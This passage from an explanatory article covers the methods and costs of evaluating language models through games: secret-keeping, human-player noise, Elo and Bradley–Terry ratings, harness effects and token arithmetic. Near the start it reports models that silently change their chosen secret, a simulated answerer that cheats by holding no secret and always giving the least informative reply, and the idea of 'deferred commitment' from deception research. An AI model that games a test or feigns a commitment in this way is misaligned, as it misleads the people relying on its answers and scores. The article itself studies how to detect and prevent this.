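Another problem arises when a model has to choose the secret itself. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o's reported choice changed during the game. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) explain why in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*. An ordinary chat model works only from the visible conversation, so if it "chooses" a word without writing it down, nothing preserves the choice. Suppose the letters on display fit both "maze" and "made", and the guesser tries Z. The correct reply is yes for "maze" and no for "made", but the conversation is the same whichever word the model chose, so its chance of saying yes is the same too.

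To test whether a model keeps to one secret, Baldelli and colleagues copied each conversation after four turns. In one copy they asked for the secret. In the others they proposed five words that still fit and asked whether each was the secret. A model passed if it said yes only to the word it had named. Four open models, with their private reasoning discarded between turns, passed in 2 to 12 percent of Hangman games. When a program had them rewrite a page of private notes every turn, they passed in 76 to 100 percent. The notes helped less consistently when the models played patients with a hidden illness, raising one model from 26 to 96 percent but another only from 12 to 18.

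In *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026) found the same fault in ChatGPT Voice. They played five rounds of a number-guessing game like the one in AR-Bench, but with five digits. Each time, ChatGPT said it had picked a number but contradicted itself by the seventh turn. In one game, its first six replies left 73685 as the only possible number, but when the player guessed it, ChatGPT replied that two digits were in the right place. In a benchmark that scores guessers, the player would have lost despite making no mistake.

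An evaluator can detect a contradiction, but an answerer can cheat without contradicting itself. Kocakir and Ugurdag also simulated one that had no secret number and always gave the reply that left the most numbers possible. Its games lasted 8.37 guesses on average, compared with 5.92 against an honest answerer. Asking a model for its secret afterwards doesn't show that it had one during the game, because it may choose one only when asked. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, a 2026 paper on deception research, calls this "deferred commitment".

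The remedy is to keep the secret outside the model's control. Kocakir and Ugurdag propose that a program choose the number, publish a cryptographic fingerprint of it before the first guess, and calculate every reply. The player can then check afterwards that the number never changed. In *Lying to Win* (2026), the model has to write its chosen object in a set field every turn, which should also help keep the object the same if the field stays in the model's context. Huang and colleagues avoid the problem by having the evaluator give the secret to the answerer.

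### Variation among human players

People can usually remember what they are thinking of, but they differ in the secrets they choose and in how hard they try. GameArena's crowd workers earned $8 an hour, and an hourly wage alone gives a player little reason to lie carefully. One player in Bluffing claimed to have been to space. When asked about the view, the player said, "I just saw the earth and came back," and described the training as sitting in a "spinny thing". The model correctly judged the claim false, but this is weak evidence that it would catch a competent liar.

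GameArena assigned models to sessions at random, so no model should systematically get the easier players. The margin of 8 points also already includes differences between players, provided that every session has a different player. If people play the same model repeatedly, their sessions resemble each other and contain less information. With m sessions per player and a correlation r between one player's results,

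effective number of sessions = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

If each player met the same model five times and the correlation between a player's results (r) were 0.2, GameArena's 149 sessions would provide only as much information as 83 independent sessions, and the margin of error would grow from 8 to 11 percentage points.

Players also improve with practice. Randomising the order in which each player meets the models prevents one model from always facing beginners. To score a model that joins months later, the evaluator can keep an old model in the rotation for comparison. If the old model's win rate has fallen from 50 to 42 percent, its opponents have probably improved, and the new model's score needs a similar upward adjustment.

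Unfinished games can also distort a win rate. Hu and colleagues counted a session as useful only if the player finished it and reported the result, which was true of 86.9 percent of sessions in the week they examined. Suppose a model would win 50 games out of 100, but players abandon 13 of the games it would have lost. Its recorded win rate would be 50/87, or 57 percent, so a model could score higher because more players got bored and quit.

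In Bluffing, the player is also the judge, since nobody else knows whether the statement was true. If a share e of players report the wrong truth value, a model with a true win rate w gets

recorded win rate = w × (1 − e) + (1 − w) × e

With a true win rate of w = 0.70 and a misreporting rate of e = 0.10, the recorded win rate is 0.66. Random misreporting pulls every score towards 50 percent and makes good and bad models look more alike. If players misreport mainly to avoid admitting defeat, the models' scores fall instead.

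### Elo and Bradley–Terry ratings

When models play each other, a win rate depends on how strong the opponents were. Ratings are meant to correct for this. The Elo system adjusts a player's rating after every game:

new rating = old rating + K × (S − E)

S is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of the step. E is the expected score, which comes from the Elo formula for the chance of winning. For GPT-6 Astra, which led Claude Opus 4.6 by about 430 points in Blood on the Clocktower, it is

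1 / (1 + 10^(−430/400)) = 1 / 1.084 = 92 percent

*Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*, a 2026 study, points out that the order of the games affects Elo ratings. Suppose models A and B both start at 1,500, with K = 32. If A wins the first game, the ratings become 1,516 and 1,484. If B wins the second, it gains 17.5 points instead of 16, because A was the favourite. B ends about 3 points ahead, although each model has won once.

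The Bradley–Terry model removes this effect by fitting all the games at once. It gives each player a strength γ such that

P(A beats B) = γ_A / (γ_A + γ_B)

Evaluators usually convert the strengths to the Elo scale with R = 400 log10 γ, which gives the same prediction formula as before. A gap of 430 points means one player is 11.9 times as strong as the other, and 11.9/12.9 is again 92 percent.

Both kinds of rating depend on the choice of opponents. *CHSM8* (2026), a study of chess programs, rated the program Matilda at 3,009 from its games against a single opponent and at 2,674 from all the games together. The higher rating corresponds to a score of 99.7 percent in 1,000 games, and changing one of those wins to a loss would have lowered it by about 50 points.

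Who moves first can also matter. In Dark Hex, a board game in which the opponent's stones are hidden, the first player won 61.6 percent of 2,424 games. Plomecka and colleagues therefore have each pair of models play in both orders from the same random starting conditions. Their ranking of 39 models uses 147,015 games, and the 95 percent intervals are about 14 points wide, but models next to each other in the middle of the ranking are at most 9 points apart. A 9-point lead means winning 51.3 percent of the time, and confirming it using only games between the two models would take nearly 12,000 games.

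A single rating for several games can hide large differences between games. In the first version of that ranking, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had almost the same overall rating, 247 and 243. Opus had the better record against Sol in every board game except chess, while Sol beat Opus by 118 to 82 at poker and did better at bargaining. *SocialGym* (2026) gave ten models a separate rating for games with a simple table of moves and payoffs. Gemma 3 4B came second, and the larger Gemma 3 12B came last. The 166-point gap between them implies that the smaller model would win 72 percent of the time.

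### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

Ratings place all players on a single scale, so if A is rated above B and B above C, A must be rated above C. Results in some games don't follow such an order. For example, suppose poker player A bluffs constantly, B bets only on strong hands and folds the rest, and C calls almost every bet. A beats B by bluffing, B beats C because C calls B's strong hands, and C beats A by calling the bluffs. Suppose also that each player wins 70 percent of games against the opponent they usually beat.

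If all pairs play equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit gives the three players the same rating and predicts a 50 percent chance of winning for each player in every match. If A and B meet nine times as often as the other pairs, the fitted ratings change even though nobody plays differently.

| Match | True win rate of the first player | Prediction, equal schedule | Prediction, A and B meet nine times as often |
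|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 70% | 50% | 67% |
| B against C | 70% | 50% | 41% |
| C against A | 70% | 50% | 41% |

The second schedule puts A first, about 61 points ahead of C, although C beats A 70 percent of the time. More games on the same schedule would only narrow the interval around the wrong prediction. Measuring every player against one fixed opponent doesn't help either, because C looks weaker than A when both play B, but stronger than B when both play A.

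Plomecka and colleagues acknowledge that their overall ranking assumes a single strength per model. An evaluator can examine how often real models form cycles (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A) by listing each pair's actual win rate beside the predicted one. A large mismatch over many games suggests that the rating doesn't capture something about how the two players interact.

### Prompts and harnesses

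GameArena used five system prompts per game, so each model played only about 30 sessions with each prompt. With so few sessions, the win rates would differ between prompts by a standard deviation of about 0.09 even if the wording had no effect. The typical standard deviation that Hu and colleagues report is 0.14, leaving out the two games in which Mistral hardly ever won. Because independent variances add, the part due to the wording is roughly

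√(0.14² − 0.09²) = 0.11

Changing the prompt therefore typically moved a win rate by about 11 points, nearly twice Claude's lead over GPT-4o in Akinator. Finding out how a model plays under other instructions would take more prompts, because more sessions with the same five would not remove this uncertainty. Some of the effect cancels out when comparing models, since all five models used the same prompts.

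Model rankings on fixed question sets can also depend on how the test is set up. *RankShift* (2026) describes studies in which changing the order of the answer options, or the method of selecting an answer, substantially altered the ranking of models on multiple-choice tests. *AlienBench* (2026), which measures the novelty of models' outputs, tested five wordings of its prompt. The median rank correlation between pairs of wordings was 0.75, so the order of the models partly changed with the wording.

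A game's harness can affect the score in more ways than a question's wording can, because it may also control the model's memory and the format in which it receives the board. In *lmgame-Bench*, modules that describe the board helped most in Sokoban, while memory mattered more in 2048. An evaluator who adds only one of these modules will favour models whose weakness that module covers.

*Learning Meta-Skills for Agent Harness Design in Test-Time AI4AI* (September 2026) measured this kind of unequal benefit on NewtonBench, where models run experiments to discover scientific laws. Removing the controller, the part of the harness that directs each model's steps, lowered the score of a Gemini model by 13.4 points, a Qwen model by 4.8 and GPT-OSS by 1.0. A separate AI system, the Builder, created the harnesses, and the controllers may have done different jobs for different models. Still, the models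 could rank quite differently without the controllers.

Measuring the effect of a harness also takes many games. *AgenticSTS* (2026) ran ten games with each of five versions of a harness for long games. The three versions that gave the model written skills when they were relevant won six games each, and the two without them won three and four. The paper acknowledges that a difference as large as three wins against six would arise by chance more than a third of the time. Detecting a true rise from 30 to 60 percent with 80 percent power would take about 40 games per version.

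Plomecka and colleagues treat a model with a changed harness as a new entrant, so its old results don't count towards its new rating. When they updated the harness for eight models, those models had to play 34,725 new games.

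## What does a game cost compared with a question set?

The 34,725 games that followed the harness update cost about $420,000 at the prices companies charge for using their models. Plomecka and colleagues don't state this figure, but it can be calculated by subtracting the cost of the other games from their total of $1.438 million. Rerunning a question set can cost less than $100 per model. Besides these running costs, an evaluator has to build the test and pay again whenever a new model comes out.

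| Type of test | Building it | Running one model | Adding a model later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question set | Writing and checking every question | The model reads each question once | One more run |
| Self-play game | Rules, a scoring program and secrets | The model plays every role and re-reads the conversation each turn | One more run |
| Game against people | Rules, a scoring program and a website | Model use plus wages | More players, and more waiting |
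| Game between models | Rules and a scoring program | No score until it has opponents | Games against the existing models, whose moves also cost money |

Question sets are usually expensive to write and cheap to run, while games tend to be the reverse.

### Writing questions and writing rules

Makers of question sets rarely publish what the writing cost, so the figures here are assumed. If an expert takes two hours to write a question and a second expert takes one hour to check it, both at $50 an hour, each question costs $150 and a set of 500 costs $75,000. Replacing the set after a leak would cost another $75,000.

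There are cheaper ways to make a question set. LogiQA took its questions from existing exams. For *PluraMath* (2026), a mathematics benchmark, machine translation into ten of its 22 languages cost $63.82. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) generated its questions automatically from five books. These methods avoid most of the writing, but someone still has to check the answers.

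A simple new game can take as little as two to three hours to add to clembench, according to Schlangen and colleagues. At $50 an hour, that costs as much as one question in the example above. The work is quick because the software already handles model access, passes messages and records the results, and because nobody has to write reference answers. A more ambitious game takes longer, and the estimate doesn't include checking whether the game measures what its author intends.

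### The token arithmetic

Companies charge for each token that a model reads, and charge more for each token it writes. In a conversation, the harness normally sends everything said so far on every turn, so the model reads the first question again and again. If each of T turns adds a tokens, then

tokens read = a × T(T + 1) / 2

If the model rereads the conversation at every turn, a game with 20 turns of 50 tokens each requires it to read 50 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 10,500 tokens, although the conversation is only 1,000 tokens long. A game of 40 turns would require 41,000, nearly four times as many. A 400-token prompt containing the rules adds another 8,000 over 20 turns.

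Caching reduces the cost of re-reading. The company stores the part of the conversation that the model has already processed and charges less for using it again. Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests and compares models, gives GPT-6 Astra's prices as $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written. Astra's users get a 90 percent discount on tokens read from the cache and pay 25 percent extra to store new ones. In the 20-turn game, the model stores 1,000 tokens and reads the other 9,500 from the cache, so the bill is the same as for

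1,000 × 1.25 + 9,500 × 0.1 = 2,200 tokens

at the full price, if the company caches conversations this short. Written reasoning matters much more. The last row of the table supposes that the model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each question.

| Part of the game | Tokens | Cost at Astra's prices |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the conversation once | 1,000 | $0.01 |
| Re-reading it every turn, without caching | 10,500 | $0.11 |
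| Re-reading it every turn, with caching | 10,500 | $0.02 |
| Writing the reasoning | 20,000 | $1.00 |

The table assumes that the harness discards the reasoning after each turn. If the harness keeps it, every turn adds 1,050 tokens, and the cost of reading rises to $2.21 without caching or $0.46 with it. But discarding or skipping reasoning to save money can change the result. Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 when the harness preserved its reasoning, and Qwen3-8B hardly ever found the hidden city when it wrote no reasoning.

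Games with many players require models to read far more tokens. If eight models each write 50 tokens in each of 20 rounds, there are 160 turns. Each turn requires reading the transcript so far, so together the models read 50 × 160 × 161 / 2 = 644,000 tokens, 61 times as many as the single guesser. Process metrics add more tokens. GameArena's replays send the model the transcript of every round a second time, which at least doubles the reading, and the model also has to write a list of candidates each time.

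Interactive tests and question sets can therefore have very different costs. In *CFAgentBench* (2026), models carry out multi-step finance tasks for construction companies, and the harness re-sends the growing history at each step. About 97 percent of the tokens were input to the model. In the benchmark made from five books, by contrast, the models under test wrote 81 percent of the tokens. Caching would greatly reduce the cost of *CFAgentBench* but have very little effect on that of the book benchmark.

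### What whole tests have cost

Running six models on the automatically generated questions for all 84 chapters of the five books cost $126.54 in total, from $5.03 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to $56.62 for Claude Opus 4.6. *PluraMath* limits each answer to 2,000 tokens, so a model writes at most a million tokens to answer the 500 problems in one language. A million tokens would cost $50 at Astra's prices.

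Harder questions without such a limit cost more. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that models typically wrote 5,000 to 30,000 tokens per question, and that running all its models on GPQA-Diamond, a selection of GPQA's science questions, cost about $180. At Astra's prices, 20,000 tokens of reasoning on one exam question cost a dollar, as much as all the reasoning in the 20-turn game.

For the best models, this makes question sets steadily more expensive to run. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of five to ten each year, but that the cost of running the best available model on three well-known benchmarks rises by a factor of 3 to 18. Both can be true because the best models are larger and write much longer reasoning. The Decoder reports that one run of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index cost $9,940 with Claude Fable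 5, twice as much as with Claude Opus 4.8. (The index combines several benchmarks, and some of them involve longer tasks rather than single questions.)

The cost of games varies even more. clembench's 817 text episodes take about 360 minutes on two Nvidia A100 processors for a model with 70 billion parameters. If a processor rents for $2 an hour, those 12 processor-hours cost $24, or about 3 cents an episode. The cost depends partly on how well the model plays, because a weak guesser takes more turns, but every model plays the same instances, and Schlangen and colleagues count a fixed and predictable cost as an advantage. In GameArena's Akinator, Mistral averaged 20 rounds and GPT-4o just over 16. If each turn reprocesses the conversation so far, Mistral would have read nearly 50 percent more tokens per game.

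At the other extreme, Patel spent about $20,000 on building a harness for Blood on the Clocktower and having models play the game. That is at most $52 for each of the 386 ranked games, since the total includes the cost of the harness.

Plomecka and colleagues give the cost of each of their ten games at list prices. Five of the games show the range of costs. Word Association resembles Codenames. Lines of Action is a board game in which each player tries to connect all their pieces. A poker match consists of 100 hands.

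| Game | Turns per side | Games played | Total cost | Cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 3.9 | 28,326 | $15,892 | $0.56 |
| Word Association | 13.0 | 9,612 | $7,049 | $0.73 |
| Lines of Action | 14.9 | 9,928 | $65,785 | $6.63 |
| Chess | 42.2 | 8,838 | $72,977 | $8.26 |
| Poker | 257.6 | 29,932 | $1,042,330 | $34.82 |

The number of turns explains much, but not all, of the difference in cost between games. Lines of Action has about a third as many turns as chess but costs 80 percent as much, because models tend to use more tokens on each move. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, used 11,826 tokens per turn in Lines of Action and 2,231 in chess. The choice of model affects cost even more. In Word Association, a turn cost 0.04 cents with GPT-6 Luna and 12.44 cents with Gemini 4 Carbon, about 300 times as much.

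A reliable comparison between models takes more games than questions. In the earlier example, telling a 55 percent player from a 49 percent one took about 1,080 games per model, compared with about 430 questions. At a dollar per game and 5 cents per question (1,000 tokens of reasoning), the games cost about $1,080 and the questions about $22. If each question needs 20,000 tokens of reasoning, the questions cost about $430.

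### Paying people to play

Using human players adds wages and waiting time. Hu and colleagues paid $8 an hour, so if a session lasted ten minutes, which is only a guess, it would cost $1.33 in wages, and all 2,240 sessions would cost about $3,000. Collecting the sessions took ten weeks, whereas a clembench run takes six hours. Each of the five models needed 448 sessions, so testing a sixth model at the same pace would take two weeks and cost about $600 in wages.

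One argument for GameArena is that it wastes little of its players' time. Hu and colleagues counted 86.9 percent of its sessions as useful, compared with 4 percent of conversations on Chatbot Arena in the same week at the end of August 2024. They counted a Chatbot Arena conversation as useful if the visitor cast at least one vote.

GameArena's players were paid workers with a task to complete, while Chatbot Arena's visitors were volunteers, many of whom presumably left once they had an answer to their question. The comparison therefore doesn't show that games hold people's attention twenty times as well. For a fair comparison, both groups would have to be paid or both unpaid. The two percentages are also a poor guide to relative cost. At 4 percent, Chatbot Arena has to provide 25 conversations for every useful one, with two models responding in each, but it pays no wages.

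The user study is better evidence, because the same people tried both sites. Hu and colleagues recruited 100 participants through CloudResearch, which finds people for online studies. Each participant played at least three rounds of a randomly assigned game on GameArena. On Chatbot Arena, they voted on responses to their own questions or to sample questions. More than 70 percent liked the games, and 45 percent liked voting. More than 80 percent were satisfied with GameArena, compared with less than 40 percent for Chatbot Arena, and over half said they would like to play the games frequently.

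People who have to think up a question for a study may well find voting duller than people who came with their own question. Still, the gap is large, which suggests that the games are fun. That would save money only if people played without pay, as they do in successful games with a purpose. People's saying they would like to play often is weak evidence that they would play unpaid.

### Twenty models make 190 pairs

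When models play each other, the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of models:

pairs = n(n − 1) / 2

If every model plays every other, five models make 10 pairs, 20 make 190 and 40 make 780. At 40 games per pair, 20 models play 7,600 games, and adding a twenty-first takes another 800. A question set needs only one run per model.

Many of these games are hardly worth playing. If one model has won its first ten games against another, the next thirty will probably add little. The framework that Plomecka and colleagues published in November 2026 therefore keeps playing only the pairs whose order is still in doubt. It handles each game separately and starts with a target number of matches for every pair in each playing order, usually 20. About every four minutes, a program fits Bradley–Terry ratings to the results so far and calculates how confident it can be about which of two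 models is better:

q = Φ(rating difference / standard error of the difference)

Here the difference counts as positive whichever model leads, and Φ is the normal distribution function, which converts a number of standard errors into a probability. A q of 0.5 means that the program has no idea which model is better. Up to 0.95 the target stays as it was. Above that, the program shrinks it:

new target = old target × (1 − x³), where x = (q − 0.95) / 0.05

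For poker, the target of 100 matches falls to 78 at 98 percent confidence and to 48 at 99 percent. If the pair has already played 60 matches, the program requests 18 more at 98 percent and none at 99 percent. If later results lower the confidence, it starts requesting matches again.

Two models don't need to play each other many times for this to work, because their ratings also draw on their results against all the other models. Savings therefore increase with the number of models. In the researchers' simulations, they rose from 62 percent with 10 models to 76 percent with 50.

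The 39 models played 147,015 games instead of the 384,200 needed for every pair to reach its full target. This cut the number of games by 61.7 percent and the cost from $3.807 million to $1.438 million. Pairs within 40 rating points of each other played nearly all their target games, while pairs at least 500 points apart played about 15 percent of theirs.

Plomecka and colleagues also disclose a counting error. In Word Association and another team game, copies of one model fill both places on a team. The program compared every player with every opponent, so it recorded each result four times and treated the copies as separate evidence. This halved the calculated standard error. A pair that was really 1.2 standard errors apart, with 88 percent confidence, would have appeared 2.4 apart, with 99 percent confidence. The program would then have cut its target from 20 matches to 8.

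The error makes little difference to the overall result because the other eight games saved 61.9 percent. Even if every scheduled pair in the two team games had played its full target number of games, the framework would have saved 53.3 percent of games and 61.0 percent of the cost.

A more serious doubt concerns what the savings are measured against. The researchers chose the full targets for practical reasons instead of calculating how many games they needed, and doubling the targets would have made the same program look more economical. A check on chess provides a better comparison. In an earlier tournament, 18 models had played all 6,120 games, so the researchers could replay it and let the program choose which results to look at. It used 1,462 games on average, and its ranking had a Kendall's tau of 0.978 with the full one. Spreading the same number of games evenly over all pairs gave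 0.959, so most of the saving came simply from playing fewer games. But even spreading needed about 2.5 times as many games to match the program's 0.978. (The check covers only one game, and the program's ratings, as opposed to its ranking, were no closer to the full tournament's.)

Testing new models is still expensive even with these savings. The 16 added after the first release cost $639,056, or about $40,000 each, including their opponents' moves. Poker accounted for $408,465 of that. Leaving poker out would have saved 72.5 percent of what the researchers spent on all 39 models. The ranking would have changed little, since removing any one game gave a ranking with a tau of at least 0.93 with the original, but the suite would have lost its main test of bluffing.
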